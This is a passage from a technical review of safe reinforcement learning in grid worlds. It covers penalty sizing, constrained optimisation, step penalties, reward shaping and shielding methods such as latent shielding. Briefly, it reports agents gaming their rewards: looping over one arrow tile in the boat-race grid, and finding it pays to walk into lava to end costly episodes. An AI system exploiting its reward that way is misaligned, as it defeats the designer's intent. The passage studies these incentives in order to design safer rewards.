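Nangue Tasse and colleagues first tested their learned penalty on a grid with one lava cell, a wall and a goal. Reaching the goal earned 1 point and each step subtracted 0.1. Each action had a 25% chance of being replaced by a random one. They compared fixed penalties from 0 to 5 and found that small ones led to policies that fell into the lava, while large ones slowed learning. The learned penalty was a good compromise between safety and learning speed.

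Raising the chance of a random action from 0 to 50% increased the learned penalty, which stayed between roughly 1.25 and 2.75. The failure rate also rose. This was unavoidable because the agent starts next to the lava, so every available policy carries a risk that no penalty can remove.

This theory doesn't cover Visual Grid World, where episodes continue after a violation. Nangue Tasse and colleagues tested a simulated robot task where episodes also continue, applying the penalty at every unsafe step. Their agent explored more safely than the other agents but had trouble earning reward.

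A rough calculation suggests that something similar would happen in Visual Grid World. An agent that earns 30 points per step with a discount factor of 0.99 should predict returns of about 3,000, while its early predictions would be near zero or below. The learned penalty would therefore rise to about 3,000, which is enough to justify a detour of more than 90 steps, although a penalty of about 63 is enough for a two-step detour.

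### Discounting and delayed failure

Discounting creates another problem when failure comes some time after the mistake that caused it, as when a car brakes too late to stop before a cliff. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) studies this problem in deterministic environments. It distinguishes states from which the agent can avoid failure forever from states where failure is inevitable. It then proves that some finite penalty, and any larger one, will keep the best policy out of the states where failure is inevitable, provided there is an upper limit T on how long failure can take from those states.

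For environments with discrete time steps, this penalty is sufficient:

p* = (G + Δ/γ − V) / γᵀ

G is an upper bound on the reward the agent can collect while doomed, and V is the lowest value of any state from which the agent can still stay safe. Δ is the most immediate reward the agent can gain by stepping into a doomed state. The bracket measures how much the agent could gain by entering a doomed state, and dividing by γᵀ compensates for the delay before the penalty.

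A delay between the mistake and the failure can greatly increase the penalty needed. If failure comes ten steps after the mistake, dividing by γᵀ multiplies the required penalty by 1.1 at a discount factor of 0.99, by 9 at 0.8 and by 165 at 0.6. Massiani and colleagues therefore advise designers to penalise the earliest sign of inevitable failure they can identify. A higher discount factor also helps, but only up to a point. If staying safe loses points at every step, a more far-sighted agent gives more weight to future losses and may need a larger penalty.

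Their satellite example shows how much the required penalty depends on the other rewards. The satellite has to keep its orbit without crashing or drifting out of radio range, and the discount factor is 0.6. If it earns 1 point only for being exactly at the desired orbit with no radial motion, any penalty above zero is enough. If it earns the point for being near the right height at any speed, the penalty has to be 111, because a satellite that is about to crash can also collect the reward. If the reward instead deducts points for high speed and thruster use, the penalty has to be 136.

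In Visual Grid World, failure is never delayed, because an agent next to a red cell can always stay where it is. The required penalty depends instead on the value of the shortcut. Massiani and colleagues note that their result extends to failures the agent can recover from, if the penalty also offsets the reward the agent can collect afterwards.

This guarantee doesn't contradict the two-action example, because Massiani and colleagues assume that a perfectly safe option exists, whereas both actions in that example carry some risk. They expect penalties to give worse results in such environments and suggest limiting risk instead. The theory in *ROSARL* allows unavoidable risk, but an agent can enter an unsafe state only once, because the episode then ends. The penalty fails in the example by Littman and colleagues because the risk is unavoidable and the penalty also keeps recurring.

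### Why not make the penalty enormous?

A designer who doesn't know the threshold could in theory choose a penalty of a million, but Massiani and colleagues warn that a very large penalty can cause poor exploration and numerical problems when the agent learns. They recommend the smallest penalty that is sufficient. Their proof also assumes exact values, and they leave open whether it holds for neural networks, where changing the prediction for one state can alter the predictions for others.

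In Visual Grid World, a large penalty for entering red cells can discourage exploration. An agent loses 10 points for standing still and 1 for an ordinary move. Leaving targets aside, with a penalty of 40, standing still is the better choice only if a move has more than a 23% chance of ending in a red cell. With a penalty of 1,000, that threshold falls to 0.9%. An agent that can't yet read the picture well would then have good reason not to move, so it would learn little about the board.

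Researchers sometimes test both a low and a high penalty because they don't know the right one. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares its method with agents that lose 1 or 1,000 points for each unsafe step. To avoid poor early exploration on the quadrotor task, these agents start with a policy that already follows the path well. An agent that learns a grid world from scratch doesn't have that advantage.

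A penalty large enough to rule out every violation makes all violations equally unacceptable. Nangue Tasse and colleagues point out that a designer may want to treat breaking a vase as less serious than hitting a baby. They suggest scaling the penalty down for lesser harms, but the safety guarantee does not apply to the smaller penalties.

### A separate cost with a limit

Another approach is to keep safety out of the reward. A constrained Markov decision process has a reward and a separate cost, and the aim is to

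maximise the expected total reward, subject to expected total cost ≤ d₀

where d₀ is the limit. Jeddi, Dehghani and Shafieezadeh (2021), in *Lyapunov-based uncertainty-aware safe reinforcement learning*, use this on a grid world much like Visual Grid World. The agent sees a colour image of the whole grid, and 5% of its moves go in a random direction. Reaching the destination earns 1,000 points and each action costs 1 point. Hitting an obstacle adds 1 to the separate cost, with a limit of either 1 or 5 hits per trip.

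The main advantage of the limit is its plain meaning, since the designer decides how many collisions are acceptable rather than how many points a collision is worth. Doubling the target reward doesn't change what the limit permits. In Visual Grid World, this change would roughly double the reward lost by taking a detour, while the penalty stayed at 40.

Finding a policy that respects the limit is harder. A common technique, the Lagrangian method, brings the penalty back by maximising

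reward − λ × (cost − d₀)

In effect, λ is a penalty that the algorithm adjusts during training. The algorithm raises λ while the cost is above the limit and lowers it when the cost is below. The agent may break the limit many times before λ is high enough.

Jeddi and colleagues tested two Lagrangian agents after searching extensively for good values of λ. With image observations and a limit of 5, one agent exceeded the limit at every obstacle density. The other stayed within it at almost all densities but earned much less reward than the researchers' own method. In another comparison, with limits of 1 and 5, both Lagrangian agents were unstable and acted unsafely during training, while the researchers' method stayed within the limits from the first episodes.

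The limit applies to the average number of collisions per episode, so an agent with a limit of 5 could finish nine episodes without a collision, hit 50 obstacles in the tenth, and still meet the limit. If the limit is zero, every episode must be free of collisions, apart from events of probability zero, because a count of collisions can't be negative. The constraint is then the same as the rule "always not red".

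He and colleagues gave the constrained agent in Visual Grid World a limit of 5. Even if the agent had met this limit, it could have broken the safety rule in every episode.

Giving an agent a memory of its past violations can turn a limit on the average across episodes into a limit on each episode. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) build the safety constraint into the state, aiming to satisfy it with probability one. Jiang, Mai and colleagues also add the accumulated cost to the state and penalise only the runs that break the constraint. With a limit of five collisions, such an agent could go unpenalised until the sixth. The one-bit memory in the two-action example is the special case where the limit is zero.

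Constraints are clearly better than penalties if the designer accepts some risk on average. Massiani and colleagues describe an agent that can either stay safe and earn nothing or take an action that earns a point and leads to failure. With the risk limit they set, the best policy takes the risky action 10% of the time. With a penalty instead, the agent always takes the risky action if the penalty is below 10 and never takes it if the penalty is above 10. At exactly 10, every mixture of the two actions is equally good, so the agent has no reason to choose 10% over any other rate.

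With a limit of zero, the evidence is more favourable to penalties. Nangue Tasse and colleagues compared their learned penalty with two constrained methods, both given a limit of zero, on a simulated robot task in which any collision ends the episode. The constrained agents still collided often. The agent with the learned penalty failed far less, though its returns were somewhat lower. The researchers were testing their own method in the setting it was designed for, but the result shows that an algorithm given a limit of zero won't necessarily meet it.

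Sharpless, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Dual-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Novel Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Formulations* that hard constraints often reduce performance and that Lagrangian methods need intricate tuning. They build on work that scores a run by its worst moment instead of adding up its penalties, so one step in a bad state counts the same as a thousand, as it does under the temporal rule.

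*Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control* (2026) tests another option, a risk-sensitive method, on a slippery grid whose shortest safe path takes eight steps. The method's final policy had a violation probability of exactly zero and a substantial chance of reaching the goal. The two comparison methods reached the goal less often and had high violation probabilities. Avoiding all risk was possible on this grid because the agent could use a "shield" action to stay safe.

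A designer can also enforce the rule outside the learning process with a filter, such as a shield. Oh and colleagues (2026) prove in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning Under Safety Filtering* that the best policy under a suitable filter can earn as much in the long run as the best safe policy. Safety then no longer depends on the size of the penalty, but the filter must be able to identify unsafe actions.

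## What do step penalties and target rewards do to the agent's behaviour?

Whether an unsafe-cell penalty is large enough depends on the other rewards and penalties. Most grid worlds also have a step penalty, a small negative reward at every time step. Leike and colleagues include one so that agents finish sooner, and He and colleagues include one to encourage movement. Neither group chose it for safety, but a step penalty can change both which policy is best and how fast the agent learns it.

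### The best route changes with the step penalty

The effect is easy to calculate on a small grid from Russell and Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. *Tiered Reward* (Zhou, Sundara Raman and colleagues, 2022) uses the version in the 2010 edition. The board has four columns and three rows, with a wall in the second cell of the middle row. The agent starts in the bottom-left corner. Reaching the goal in the top-right corner earns 1 point, and entering the lava directly below it loses 1 point. Both end the episode. A move goes in the chosen direction with probability 0.8 and slips to each side with probability 0.1.

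Two routes of five moves lead to the goal. One goes up the left side and along the top, while the other goes along the bottom and up past the lava. Solving the grid exactly, without discounting, gives these results:

| Step penalty | What changes in the best policy | Chance of ending in lava |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.027 | Goes up the left side; if it slips into the cell beside the lava, pushes against the wall until it slips away | 0% |
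| 0.027 to 0.085 | From the cell beside the lava, moves straight up and risks a slip | 1.4% |
| 0.085 to 0.453 | If it slips right at the start, continues past the lava instead of turning back | 2.7% |
| 0.453 to 0.731 | From the cell below the lava, walks into it | 3.6% |
| 0.731 to 1.56 | Chooses the route past the lava from the start | 19% |
| 1.56 to 1.65 | Goes along the bottom and into the lava | 79% |
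| Above 1.65 | Also walks into the lava from the cell beside it | 89% |

The lava penalty is 1 point in every row. At the usual step penalty of 0.04, the best policy already carries a 1.4% risk of entering the lava, which the agent could avoid completely. To do so, it would have to push against the wall for five steps on average, and half the time it would then slip downwards and have to go all the way round.

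### When it pays to end the episode

With a large enough step penalty, lava becomes attractive because it stops further losses. *AI Safety Gridworlds* creates the same incentive on boards where movement is deterministic. Each step costs 1 point, the goal earns 50, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps. On the "lava world" board, entering lava costs 50 points and ends the episode. In the code that Leike and colleagues published, the lava is only two moves from the start, which gives these returns:

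| Outcome | Return |
|---|---|
| Takes the shortest safe path (8 moves) | 42 |
| Walks straight into the lava (2 moves) | −52 |
| Never finds the goal | −100 |

An agent that knows the way to the goal gets a higher return by avoiding the lava, but one that cannot find the goal loses 48 fewer points by walking into the lava than by continuing to search. Suppose a successful search takes 50 steps. The agent's return is then 0 if it succeeds and −100 if it fails, while walking into the lava returns −52. Searching therefore has the higher expected return only if the chance of success is above 48%.

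This also makes the scores misleading. Leike and colleagues trained two agents on one layout and tested them on boards where the lava had shifted, where they averaged −72.5 and −78.5. In some runs the agent went straight at the lava, and in others it bumped into the same wall for the whole episode. Bumping into a wall is harmless but scores −100, so the unsafe failures score better than the harmless ones. The agents had not trained on the shifted boards, so their behaviour there doesn't show that they had learned to end episodes early.

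The incentive is stronger in the code for island navigation. The paper describes the visible and hidden rewards on this board as identical, but in the code the 50-point penalty for water counts only towards the hidden reward. In the visible reward, the agent loses only the usual point per step. The water is three cells from the start, so the agent can end the episode with a loss of 3 points, whereas it loses 100 if it searches for the goal and fails. MASA's *Safety Gridworlds*, which documents a later adaptation of these boards, warns that agents can often improve their return by triggering unsafe situations. The adapted *Island Navigation* has a default limit of 300 steps, so a failed search would lose the agent 300 points if the penalty is still one point per step.

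To remove the incentive, the penalty for an unsafe ending has to exceed the total step penalties the agent could still incur. For a step penalty *c*, that total is *c* times the number of remaining steps, or at most *c*/(1 − γ) with discount factor γ.

Visual Grid World avoids this problem because an agent that enters a red cell loses 40 points and the episode continues, so it doesn't escape any step penalties. If red cells ended the episode, an agent that couldn't find any targets would lose 40 points by entering a red cell immediately and 500 by moving around until the end. Even with a discount factor of 0.99, the penalties for those 500 steps would add up to about 99 points.

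### Standing still

In Visual Grid World, the agent loses 9 more points for standing still than for an ordinary move. This gives it a reason to move before it has learned to find targets. If the penalty were the same for every action, an agent at that stage would do best to stay where it was, since moving could only add the risk of entering a red cell.

However, the extra penalty doesn't rule out idleness. An agent that steps back and forth between two safe cells loses 500 points per episode, a tenth of what it would lose by standing still.

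On the fixed layout, the constrained agent, which had a separate limit on violations, averaged −2,925 points and 13.43 violations. It would lose 500 points for 500 ordinary steps and at most about 524 more for the violations. The remaining loss of at least 1,901 points must come from steps without movement, each of which loses 9 points more than an ordinary step. The agent therefore failed to move on at least 211 of its 500 steps on average, though some of these may have been attempts to walk into a wall.

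### One goal or many targets

In lava world, the goal ends the episode, so a two-step detour lowers the total reward by only 2 points, while walking into the lava instead of reaching the goal lowers it by 94. A skilled agent therefore has no incentive to take a shortcut through the lava.

In Visual Grid World, a skilled agent loses far more reward by taking a detour, and almost all of that loss is target reward. Setting the step penalty to zero would therefore barely change its incentive to cross a red cell.

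An agent therefore has an incentive to act unsafely before it has found the goal if lava ends the episode, but only once it has become good at the task if the targets are repeated.

### Rewards that shrink with time

MiniGrid, a widely used set of small grid tasks, has no step penalty. As Zhou and colleagues describe it, an agent that succeeds receives

1 − 0.9 × (steps taken / step limit)

and an agent that fails receives 0. In the Farama Foundation's *Lava Gap*, a MiniGrid task where the agent has to pass through a gap in a strip of lava, touching the lava ends the episode with a reward of 0.

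An agent that can't reach the goal gains nothing by ending the episode early, because running out of time also scores 0. But the reward gives it no reason to stay out of the lava either.

An agent that can reach the goal still earns more by reaching it sooner. Suppose the limit is 100 steps and the agent can choose a safe route of 20 steps or a slippery one of 10 steps beside lava. The safe route earns 0.82. The short route earns 0.91 if the agent survives, so its average reward is higher as long as the chance of falling into the lava is below about 9.9%.

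### Why step penalties speed up learning

Koenig and Simmons (1993) showed in *Complexity Analysis of Real-Time Reinforcement Learning* that a simple change in how a task is represented can make an apparently intractable learning problem tractable. Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022) summarise the two representations compared in *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*. With a *goal reward*, the agent gets 1 point at the goal and 0 everywhere else. With an *action penalty*, it loses 1 point per step until it reaches the goal.

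The analysis concerns Q-learning, a method that keeps an estimate of the return from each action in each state. If all estimates start at zero and only reaching the goal earns a reward, the estimates stay at zero and the agent moves at random until it happens to reach the goal. In a corridor where one of two actions leads forward and the other sends the agent back to the start, making 20 correct moves in a row by chance would take about 2 million steps on average, and each extra cell would double that.

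With an action penalty, the estimate for an action falls below zero once the agent has tried it. Untried actions still have an estimate of zero, so the agent prefers them and works through them systematically. The number of steps it needs grows at most in proportion to the number of actions times the square of the number of states.

This is a drawback for safe exploration because actions that lead into unsafe cells also start at zero, so they look attractive until the agent has tried them.

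### The action gap

Sowerby and colleagues tested these rewards on a chain of 60 cells with the agent at one end and the goal at the other, using a discount factor of 0.95. They also calculated the action gap, the difference in value between the best action and the second-best one. If the agent's estimates are off by more than half the gap, the wrong action can look better.

| Reward | Action gap |
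|---|---|
| 1 at the goal | 0.0024 |
| −1 per step | 0.0485 |
| Both | 0.0509 |

These figures match the value lost by wasting one move at the start of the chain. The goal is 59 moves away, so its reward is worth 0.95⁵⁹, or about 0.0485, at the start. A wasted move delays the reward by a step, which reduces that value by 5%, or 0.0024. With an action penalty, a wasted move adds one more lost point at the end of the trip, which reduces the value at the start by 0.0485.

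In the experiment, the agent learned faster with the action penalty or the combined reward than with the goal reward. The larger gap probably doesn't fully explain this. On this chain, subtracting 1 from each value under the goal reward and multiplying the result by 20 gives exactly the value under the action penalty, so the gap and the range of values are both 20 times larger. The larger gap helps if the agent's errors have a fixed size, but not if they grow with the rewards.

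The starting estimates explain the difference better. Starting at zero under the action penalty is equivalent to starting at 1, the highest possible value, under the goal reward. This fits Koenig and Simmons's finding that changing the initial estimates also makes learning tractable.

An agent can also learn the same best policy faster with one reward table than with another. On the textbook grid, Sowerby and colleagues compared the usual rewards of −0.04 per step, 1 for the goal and −1 for lava with the values their algorithm chose, which were −0.0223, 0.6119 and −1. Over 100,000 steps, the agent's preferred action matched the intended policy 83,666 times with the usual rewards and 88,364 times with the new ones. The better table had the smaller step penalty, so a larger penalty doesn't always help.

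### Potential-based shaping

A designer may give the agent hints, such as a bonus for moving towards the target, but careless hints can reward behaviour the designer didn't intend. In the "boat race" grid from *AI Safety Gridworlds*, the agent is meant to complete laps of a track, and it earns 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the right direction. It can earn just as much by stepping back and forth over one tile, and both agents that Leike and colleagues tested learned to do so.

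Potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999, prevents such loops from paying. The designer gives each state *s* a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds this to the reward for moving from *s* to *s′*:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

If the potential is the negative of the distance to the target and there is no discounting, a step closer earns 1 point and a step away loses 1, so stepping back and forth earns nothing overall.

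Over an episode of T steps, everything cancels except the two ends. The discounted total is

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the potential is zero wherever an episode ends, the total depends only on the starting state. Every policy gains or loses the same amount, so the best policy doesn't change. Devidze (2024), in *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, lists this invariance among the desirable properties of a designed reward. The invariance can fail if the potential isn't set to zero in lava, because the agent's return then depends on which lava cell it dies in.

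Shaping also preserves the faults of the original rewards. If the best policy was to walk into lava, it still is.

Shaping also doesn't always speed up learning. Zhou and colleagues tested it on a grid where the agent has to collect four flags in order before reaching the goal. With Q-learning and initial estimates of zero, the agent with the shaped reward learned far more slowly than one with a plain action penalty. Because the potentials were negative, the agent received a positive bonus for staying at the same stage. With a potential of −100 and a discount factor of 0.9, for example, the bonus is −90 + 100 = 10 points per step. This outweighs a step penalty of 1, so actions the agent has already tried get higher estimates than untried ones, which are still at zero.

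*Navigating Noisy Feedback* (Lin, Shi and colleagues, 2024) found a clearer benefit in a grid world with a key and a locked door. A model scored how close each state was to completing the task. Some agents received the score itself as a reward, and others received the change in score from one state to the next. Many of the step penalties tested prevented agents rewarded with the score itself from learning the task. Agents rewarded for the change were much less sensitive to the penalty, though the study trained only three copies for each setting.

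### Tiered Reward

Zhou and colleagues propose a simple test for tasks in which goals and unsafe cells both end the episode. A reward table passes if

r_unsafe < r_step / (1 − γ) < r_goal

where r_step is the reward for a step on any other cell. The middle term is the return from wandering forever. Ending in an unsafe cell has to be worse than that, and reaching the goal has to be better.

The reason is clear from what happens if the agent enters lava one step later. A delay from step *t* to step *t* + 1 changes its return by

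γᵗ × (r_step − (1 − γ) × r_unsafe)

This is positive exactly when the left-hand inequality holds, so the agent benefits from reaching the lava later. By the same calculation, the agent benefits from reaching the goal sooner.

Zhou and colleagues prove that a table that passes leads to a *Pareto-optimal* policy, meaning that no other policy does at least as well at every point in time, both at having reached the goal and at having avoided the unsafe cells, and better at some point. They give three examples for the textbook grid with a discount factor of 0.9, which makes the middle term ten times the step reward.

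| Lava | Step | Goal | Middle term | Passes? | Pareto-optimal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| −1 | −0.1 | 1 | −1 | No | Yes |
| −1 | −0.9 | 0 | −9 | No | No |

As the middle row shows, a table can fail the test and still lead to a Pareto-optimal policy. But putting the three rewards in the right order does not guarantee one. Zhou and colleagues drew 1,000 random tables in which lava was worth less than an ordinary step and the goal was worth more. Of these, 90.5% led to a policy that was not Pareto-optimal.

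Lava world fails the test at the discount factor of 0.99 used to train its agents, because entering lava gives −51 points, including the step penalty, while wandering forever is worth −100.

Passing the test doesn't guarantee safety. A fast, risky policy can be Pareto-optimal even if a slower policy avoids the lava completely, because neither policy is both faster and safer than the other. The test also doesn't apply to Visual Grid World, where neither targets nor red cells end the episode.

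Tiered Reward extends the idea to tasks with several stages, or tiers. All rewards are zero or negative, and each tier's reward must be more than 1/(1 − γ) times as negative as that of the tier above, where γ is the discount factor. If γ is 0.9, four tiers could have rewards of 0, −0.1, −1.1 and −11.1.

Zhou and colleagues tested this on three MiniGrid tasks with image observations, training 30 copies of each agent. Agents learned fastest overall with Tiered Reward, although shaping was ahead at first on a board with four rooms. None of the tasks involved lava, so the results don't measure safety. On the four-room board, using more than five tiers made learning worse, probably because scaling the rewards to between −1 and 0 made those of the best tiers almost identical.

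### Checking a reward table before training

A designer can check what a reward table favours by computing the best policy on a few small layouts and counting its violations. An 8 by 8 board with one target has only about 4,000 combinations of agent and target positions, so value iteration, a standard method, can solve it quickly without a neural network. The method starts with a guess for the value of every state, then repeatedly replaces each value with the best available sum of immediate reward and discounted future value until the values stop changing.

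Suppose targets in Visual Grid World appear alternately at two places on either side of a red cell. The direct route takes two moves and the shortest safe path takes four. The table below gives hand calculations, using the published rewards, for this layout and for ones where the two places are further apart with one red cell still in the way.

| Moves on direct route | Moves on safe path | Points per step, direct | Points per step, safe |
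|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 30.0 | 24.3 |
| 3 | 5 | 19.7 | 19.2 |
| 4 | 6 | 14.5 | 15.8 |

Crossing the red cell is better in the first two layouts. In the one with the shortest route, the best policy commits 250 violations in a 500-step episode, and the unsafe-cell penalty would have to exceed 51.5 points to prevent this. Discounting at 0.99 doesn't change which route is better here, but the designer should make this comparison with the discount factor used in training and the benchmark's own definition of a violation.

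The designer should also compare the total rewards for simple failures, such as entering an unsafe cell immediately, standing still and wandering until time runs out. In lava world, an agent gets a higher total reward by dying quickly than by searching for the target and failing to reach it. The designer would miss this by looking only at the best policy, which commits no violations.

The results also help interpret a trained agent's violations. If the best policy is safe but the trained agent isn't, the problem is in the learning or in how the agent processes the image. If the best policy is unsafe but the trained agent rarely breaks the rule, something other than the published rewards is keeping it safe.

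## How do the tested agents avoid unsafe cells, and what are they told in advance?

He and colleagues tested four agents on Visual Grid World. One can run the simulator ahead before each move to check whether it leads into a red cell. The other three start with no information about red cells and must learn about them from experience. The violation counts alone don't show this difference in what the agents are given.

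### Rewards and safety labels

The least informed agents receive images, rewards and, in some cases, a label that marks the current state as safe or unsafe. The simplest of them is Dreamer, by Hafner and colleagues. It learns a *world model*, a set of neural networks that predict what the agent will see and what reward it will get after each action, and then practises inside this model. With the settings for Visual Grid World, it takes about 3.75 million imagined steps for every 500 real ones. Entering an imagined red cell harms nothing, so the agent should need fewer real violations to learn. Plain Dreamer's only safety mechanism is the penalty in the reward.

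Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, is a common baseline for agents with a separate limit on violations. It has no world model. It acts with its current policy, then uses that experience to estimate how small changes to the policy would affect reward and violations. It picks the change with the highest estimated reward that keeps estimated violations within the limit. These estimates are reliable only close to the current policy, so CPO also caps how far the policy can move in one update. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) tests a version on grid worlds that collects 2,048 steps of experience at a time. If a change is too large, the agent tries up to 15 step sizes, each 0.8 times the last.

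He and colleagues trained CPO for twice as many steps as the other agents. On the fixed layout, it still had about 3.6 times as many violations per training step as plain Dreamer, which had no safety limit. CPO is a weak baseline for a shield built on Dreamer because part of the gap between them comes from Dreamer's world model.

Goodall and Belardinelli's results on the Atari game *Seaquest* help separate the two effects. One of their rules requires a submarine that picks up a diver to surface within 30 steps. The agents here use a later version of Dreamer, and the results are averages over five runs.

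| Agent | Score | Violation rate (× 10⁻⁴) |
|---|---|---|
| CPO | 342 | 22.0 |
| Dreamer, no safety mechanism | 2,440 | 17.9 |
| Dreamer with a self-adjusting penalty | 580 | 1.9 |
| Dreamer with the RECREG shield | 2,700 | 2.5 |

The shielded agent seems to commit almost 90% fewer violations than CPO. It commits no fewer than the penalised Dreamer agent, but its score is more than four times as high.

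CPO can also meet its limit without completing the task. On Bridge Crossing, a slippery 20-by-20 grid with lava, Goodall and Belardinelli required agents to avoid the lava in at least 95% of episodes. CPO avoided it in 98.2%, but its average reward was zero, so it wasn't reaching the goal. A simple agent with a fixed penalty was safe just as often and reached the goal in 99.8% of episodes.

### Latent shielding, step by step

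Latent shielding, introduced by He and colleagues, adds a safety check to Dreamer. "Latent" refers to the world model's compressed description of the situation, which uses 230 numbers instead of the image's 12,288.

The world model learns to produce this description from the images. It also learns to predict the next description from the current one and an action. Training brings this prediction closer to the description the model produces from the next image. With enough training, the model can predict several steps ahead without new images.

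He and colleagues add a network that reads a description and predicts whether the state is unsafe. It learns from the simulator's labels for states the agent has visited, with extra weight on violations. The shield then checks each action as follows:

1. The agent proposes an action.
2. The shield imagines N futures that begin with this action and continue for H steps in total. After the first step, the agent's own policy chooses the actions, with some random noise. In Visual Grid World, N is 20 and H is 2.
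3. The network labels every imagined state. A future counts as unsafe if it contains at least one unsafe state.
4. If the share of unsafe futures exceeds a threshold, the shield tries the other actions until it finds a safe future. If it finds none, it picks an action at random.

He and colleagues lower the threshold during training, so the shield becomes stricter as the model improves. In the text of their paper, the threshold falls steadily from 0.5 to 0.125, but their table of settings gives a final value of 0.15. With 20 futures, the share of unsafe ones is always a multiple of 0.05, so the difference can matter only when exactly three are unsafe. A threshold of 0.125 then blocks the action, while a threshold of 0.15 allows it under the published pseudocode but blocks it under the formula in the main text. This probably makes little difference to the results, but anyone repeating the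 experiment has to choose which version to follow.

Twenty futures give only a rough estimate of the risk. If the world model predicts a 30% chance that an action ends in a red cell, a shield that blocks actions with four or more unsafe futures would still allow that action about 11% of the time. The problem is smaller in Visual Grid World because movement is deterministic, so a good model should predict nearly the same result for the first move every time.

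The shield can also be too cautious. Suppose the agent is two cells to the left of a red cell and proposes to move right. That move is safe, but if the agent would probably move right again, most of the imagined futures end in the red cell. The shield then blocks the first move, although it could have waited and blocked the second. The agent also receives a punishment for the override, so it may learn to stay farther from red cells than the rule requires.

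### Why the shield starts late

An untrained safety network can make the shield block useful exploration, so He and colleagues introduce the shield gradually. It is off for the first 10 episodes, five of which consist of random moves. It then runs in every third episode until episode 20, every other episode until episode 30, and every episode after that. About 22 of the first 30 episodes, or 11,000 steps, have no shield.

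To test this schedule, they trained five agents with it and five without it on the fixed layout and compared their first 100 episodes. Both groups began with about the same reward, but the agents with the schedule then consistently earned more. The published comparison covers only reward. An agent whose shield runs from the start might commit fewer violations in those episodes, even if it learns the task more slowly.

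When the shield overrides the agent, the published pseudocode stores the action that the agent *proposed* with the result of the action that the shield *executed*. A world model trained on these records could learn that walking towards a red cell leads somewhere safe. This may just be a notation error, since the published agent avoids most red cells.

Latent shielding can't guarantee safety on the real board, because its check depends on the accuracy of the world model. The agent also has to enter some red cells before the network can recognise them, unless it has training data from elsewhere. When the shield overrides an action, researchers can turn the imagined futures back into images to see what it predicted, which is an advantage over methods without a model.

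### Looking ahead in the simulator

Bounded prescience shielding, the method that inspired latent shielding, uses the simulator instead of a world model. It checks the possible action sequences up to a fixed horizon and blocks a move if every sequence starting with that move leads to a violation. In the example with the red cell two steps away, this shield would allow the first move right, because the agent could still stop or turn back.

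The main drawback is the amount of computation, which grows exponentially with the horizon. Visual Grid World has five actions, so looking two steps ahead means checking 25 action sequences, slightly more than the 20 futures in the latent shield. Looking ten steps ahead would mean checking almost 10 million.

*Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (2021) applied the method, with a horizon of five steps, to agents that had already learned to play. In 30 runs per rule, the agents never broke a rule that a short look-ahead can enforce, and they needed no further training. But one rule for *Bowling* would need a horizon of hundreds of frames, far too many to search.

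In Visual Grid World, the agent with this shield had no violations in training or testing, as expected on a board where it can always stay in a safe cell. The shield was less reliable on Cliff Driver, where He and colleagues made the car sometimes repeat its previous action instead of taking the chosen one, and only four levels of acceleration were available to the shield. With a 50% chance of repetition, the agent averaged about 80 violations during training. The latent-shielding agent averaged 92, even though its shield checked only 20 predicted futures per step (10 according to the table of settings), compared with 1,024 for the simulator-based shield.

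Perfect protection may also leave gaps in what the agent learns. He and colleagues gave three of the world models the same starting image and the same ten actions, then compared the images they predicted. The latent-shielding agent's predictions looked the most accurate. He and colleagues suggest that the agent with the simulator-based shield has trouble representing red cells because it never enters them. The comparison was informal, but the concern is reasonable if someone later wants to remove the shield.

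### Shields from a complete model

A designer who can describe the whole environment can calculate the shield before training starts. The description has to include every state relevant to safety, every action and the probability of every outcome. Writing it by hand is difficult, which is one reason reinforcement learning researchers have seldom used such shields.

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, by Pranger and Könighofer (June 2026), automates this work for MiniGridSafe, an extension of MiniGrid with slippery tiles, unreliable controls and moving opponents. A single command translates a grid into PRISM, a language for describing probabilistic systems. The PRISM model is readable, so a user can check that it gives a slippery tile the right probabilities.

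TempestPy, Pranger and Könighofer's Python library for building shields, then uses this model to calculate the risk of every action in every state. As explained earlier, this risk assumes that the agent behaves as safely as possible after the action. The shield compares the risks with the designer's threshold and turns them into a mask, a list of the actions that the agent may choose from. For example, suppose the moves from one cell have these risks:

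| Move | Risk | Allowed at 0.01? | Allowed at 0.001? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Away from the lava | 0.0004 | Yes | Yes |
| Along the lava, either way | 0.004 | Yes | No |
| Towards the lava | 0.04 | No | No |

If every action exceeds the threshold, the mask allows only the least risky one.

The learning algorithm has to support masks. For algorithms that don't, TempestPy offers a shield that replaces an unsafe action after the agent has chosen it, as the latent shield does. Pranger and Könighofer warn that such corrections can bias learning, because the agent sees the result of an action it didn't choose.

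They tested the mask on a slippery cliff, where the agent has to pass lava to reach the goal. The agent has a 0.1 probability of slipping north or south, depending on the tilt of the tile. It earns 1 point at the goal and loses 1 point in the lava. They trained agents with thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 and agents without a shield, and averaged five runs of each.

Both shielded agents earned high rewards early in training and had few violations. A few violations are expected because both thresholds allow some risk. The unshielded agent also reached a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava. Pranger and Könighofer published these results as curves without a table, so the size of the difference is hard to state exactly.

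In the second test, the agent has to avoid an opponent that patrols the grid. The shield's model treats the opponent as if it were trying to catch the agent, and the threshold is zero. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal and kept avoiding the opponent. The unshielded agent's reward stayed low, and the opponent kept catching it. This shield helped with both the task and safety, probably because the agent no longer had to learn avoidance by trial and error.

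In both tests, the shielded agent had a large advantage because its shield contained the position of every hazard and the exact slip probabilities before the first step, while the unshielded agent had to discover them. The shield also reads the true state of the grid, so it works even if the agent can't recognise lava. The tests therefore show how valuable a correct model is, but they don't show that the method would beat another method that had the same model. The current software has to list every state separately, which limits it to small environments.

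### Looking past the horizon

A latent shield that looks two steps ahead can miss a danger that takes longer to arrive. *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023) illustrates this with a robot on a grid where a conveyor belt leads to acid. By the time the acid is within two steps, the robot can no longer get off the belt.

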